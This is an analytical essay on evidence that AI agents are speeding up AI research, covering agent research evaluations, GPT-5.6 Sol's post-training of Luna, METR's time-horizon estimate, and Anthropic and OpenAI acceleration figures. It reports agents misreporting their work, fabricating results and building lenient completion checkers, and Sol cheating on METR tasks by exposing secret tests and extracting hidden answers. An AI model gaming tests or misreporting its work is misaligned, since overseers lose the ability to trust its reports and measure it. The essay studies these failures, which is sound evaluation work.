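The agents did better than their zero for complete success suggests, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. If a question has 20 research conditions and an agent has an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 20 only 0.836²⁰ ≈ 3% of the time, so no success in 15 attempts is the most likely result. Many of the misses were also in documentation, with required files or records inadequate in 128 papers and scientific targets missed in 83.

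The failures of integrity are more serious. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent reported work it had never done. Such errors take a lot of work to find when the question is open-ended, because no test score reveals them.

These results seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model's description of its method differed from its code in all 15 papers. The integrity check fails even careless mismatches, which may partly explain the difference. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was also told to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or misrepresented results before they reached a draft.

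Lee and colleagues examined the logs of 64 submissions and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of its launch script. It then built its completion checker from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall in the paper instead of fixing it.

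It isn't clear that more time would have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger agents, worked for a median of 2.9 hours, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, among the weakest, worked for 19.5 hours. For any given agent, longer runs did not tend to produce better or worse papers.

One reason to be cautious about the ranking is that GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and came first. The scientists had reviewed and edited the grading conditions, which leaves less room for bias than an open question about quality would. The older agents also scored too low for a slight preference for Astra's own style to explain.

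### What Sol did for Luna

OpenAI's best-known claim about automated post-training is that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex. Sol had to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

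Her colleague Jason Liu later explained that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. The task was to adapt that recipe to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but still called it "a huge deal".

Both descriptions can be right. Saving four person-weeks of skilled work is substantial, and the work was on a real product rather than a benchmark. But people had already developed the training method and shown that it worked on a closely related model, so the task was closer to reproducing a method with the code available than to rediscovering it. In InnovationEval, where Sol had to find a better method itself, it achieved 15% of the human gain. Kirgis and colleagues also note that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna,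 so outsiders can't tell how often people stepped in or how much they checked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which announced the model family, reports results from an internal evaluation suite based on real research tasks. OpenAI calls the overall score the RSI Index. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
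| Debugging research systems | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Writing code for graphics processors | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| NanoGPT | 9.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| RSI Index | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

Sol's index is 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5's, and the largest published gain is in code for graphics processors, an engineering task. On the two tests that involve training models, the cheaper Terra did slightly better than Sol. Outsiders can't reconstruct the index from these scores. The plain average of the four tests is 47.3 for Sol and 30.2 for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI must weight the tests unevenly or include others it hasn't listed.

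OpenAI also reported that its active researchers generated more than twice as many tokens a day with GPT-5.6 as they ever had with GPT-5.5. Over six months, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold. An agent can use many tokens repeating a useless experiment, and OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

### An outside estimate that depends on cheating

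METR tested Sol before its release and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. If METR counts cheating as failure, which is its standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, a range in which METR no longer trusts its task suite. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gives an estimate of 71 hours, but the confidence interval is wide because this leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

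Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, could understate a model's ability because the model may also be able to solve the task honestly, but counting a stolen answer as a solution overstates it.

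METR therefore relied instead on the benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That seems sensible, but the conclusion is less independent than one based on direct measurement would be. METR says that OpenAI's review of the text didn't change any of its conclusions.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

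Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. This doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, but Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (summarized in METR's *Notes*, 2026). The inference is weaker if agents write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have thought worth writing before.

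Anthropic's estimate was lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speedup from AI as large but still short of double. In a version it did not publish, Anthropic's best guess was only slightly under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. Those few decisions may still be the important ones. In the shadow evaluations, both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, which largely determined what they could achieve in the rest of the week.

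The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

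METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the growth rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

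In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the discussion site LessWrong, the user nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the acceleration. The user points out that OpenAI's capability scores also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores changed pace only in late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR partly allows for this, saying that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's scores are rising fast because of a post-training method that people developed, and the pace need not increase again.

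### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well OpenAI's base models predict held-out text from the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. It is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% (a factor of e^0.022), and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

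If agents caused this change, they are already doing more for AI research than any rediscovery test would suggest. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the default should be a simpler explanation, in which OpenAI, having reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Consistent with this account, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A long flat period makes any later progress look like a sharp acceleration. The same article mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

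The acceleration also doesn't appear as a break in the trends of two broad capability indexes. In a note covered by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

The measure has a more basic limitation for post-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. The loss curve would therefore be the same whether or not an agent invented a method as good as SDPO.

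### Is invention the bottleneck?

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents can speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient. They don't think this will lead to explosive progress, because research also requires people to choose hypotheses and recognize dead ends. If those parts remain slow, Amdahl's law limits the total speedup, even if agents do everything else a hundred times as fast.

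Others expect execution alone to make a large difference. Suppose a team has ten good ideas a month but time to test only two. Agents that could test all ten would give the team five times as many results without contributing any ideas. Many teams may be in this position, since the researchers Owen interviewed spent most of their time coding and debugging. The gain would stop when the team ran out of ideas or, perhaps sooner, computing power.

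Much past progress also came from work other than inventing algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public training recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If this holds for larger models, agents could speed up pretraining a good deal by collecting and filtering data. Results on InnovatorBench suggest that agents were already better at these tasks than at designing loss functions.

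Some people expect AI to be capable of invention soon. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's Anthropic report as showing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

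In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

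How useful mathematics is as a guide to AI research depends on the kind of research. A proof is right or wrong, and checking it is usually much easier than finding it. Each test of a post-training method takes hours of computing and gives a noisy result, and the method may stop working on a larger model. Still, candidates for a better GRPO can be scored, which makes the search for one more like mathematics than the question about personas was. If agents are about to become inventive in AI research, post-training is one of the likelier areas for this to appear first.

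### What would settle it

A twofold speedup doesn't show which of these views is right. If AI had simply made part of the research instantaneous, that part would have to be 47% of the work (1 − 1/1.9) to produce a speedup of 1.9. One of Owen's researchers thought a perfect coding agent could save 60% of working hours, so coding alone could explain the speedup, without AI contributing any ideas. A sustained speedup of four or five times would be much harder to explain by coding alone, provided that it didn't come from more computing power.

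The next year of OpenAI's loss record will also help distinguish between the explanations. If the company was catching up on delayed work, the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas the fast decline should continue if agents are causing it. For Anthropic, nostalgebraist's explanation predicts a single change of pace, so a second one after late 2025 would be evidence against it.

Companies could supply the most direct evidence by recording, for each change to a training recipe, whether a person or an agent proposed it, how many other proposals failed, and whether it still helped at full scale. If agents had proposed many of the lasting improvements, that would be strong evidence that invention is no longer the bottleneck. If people had proposed nearly all of them and agents had done the testing, the company could still be making progress twice as fast, and its agents would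 be doing for many methods what Sol did for Luna.
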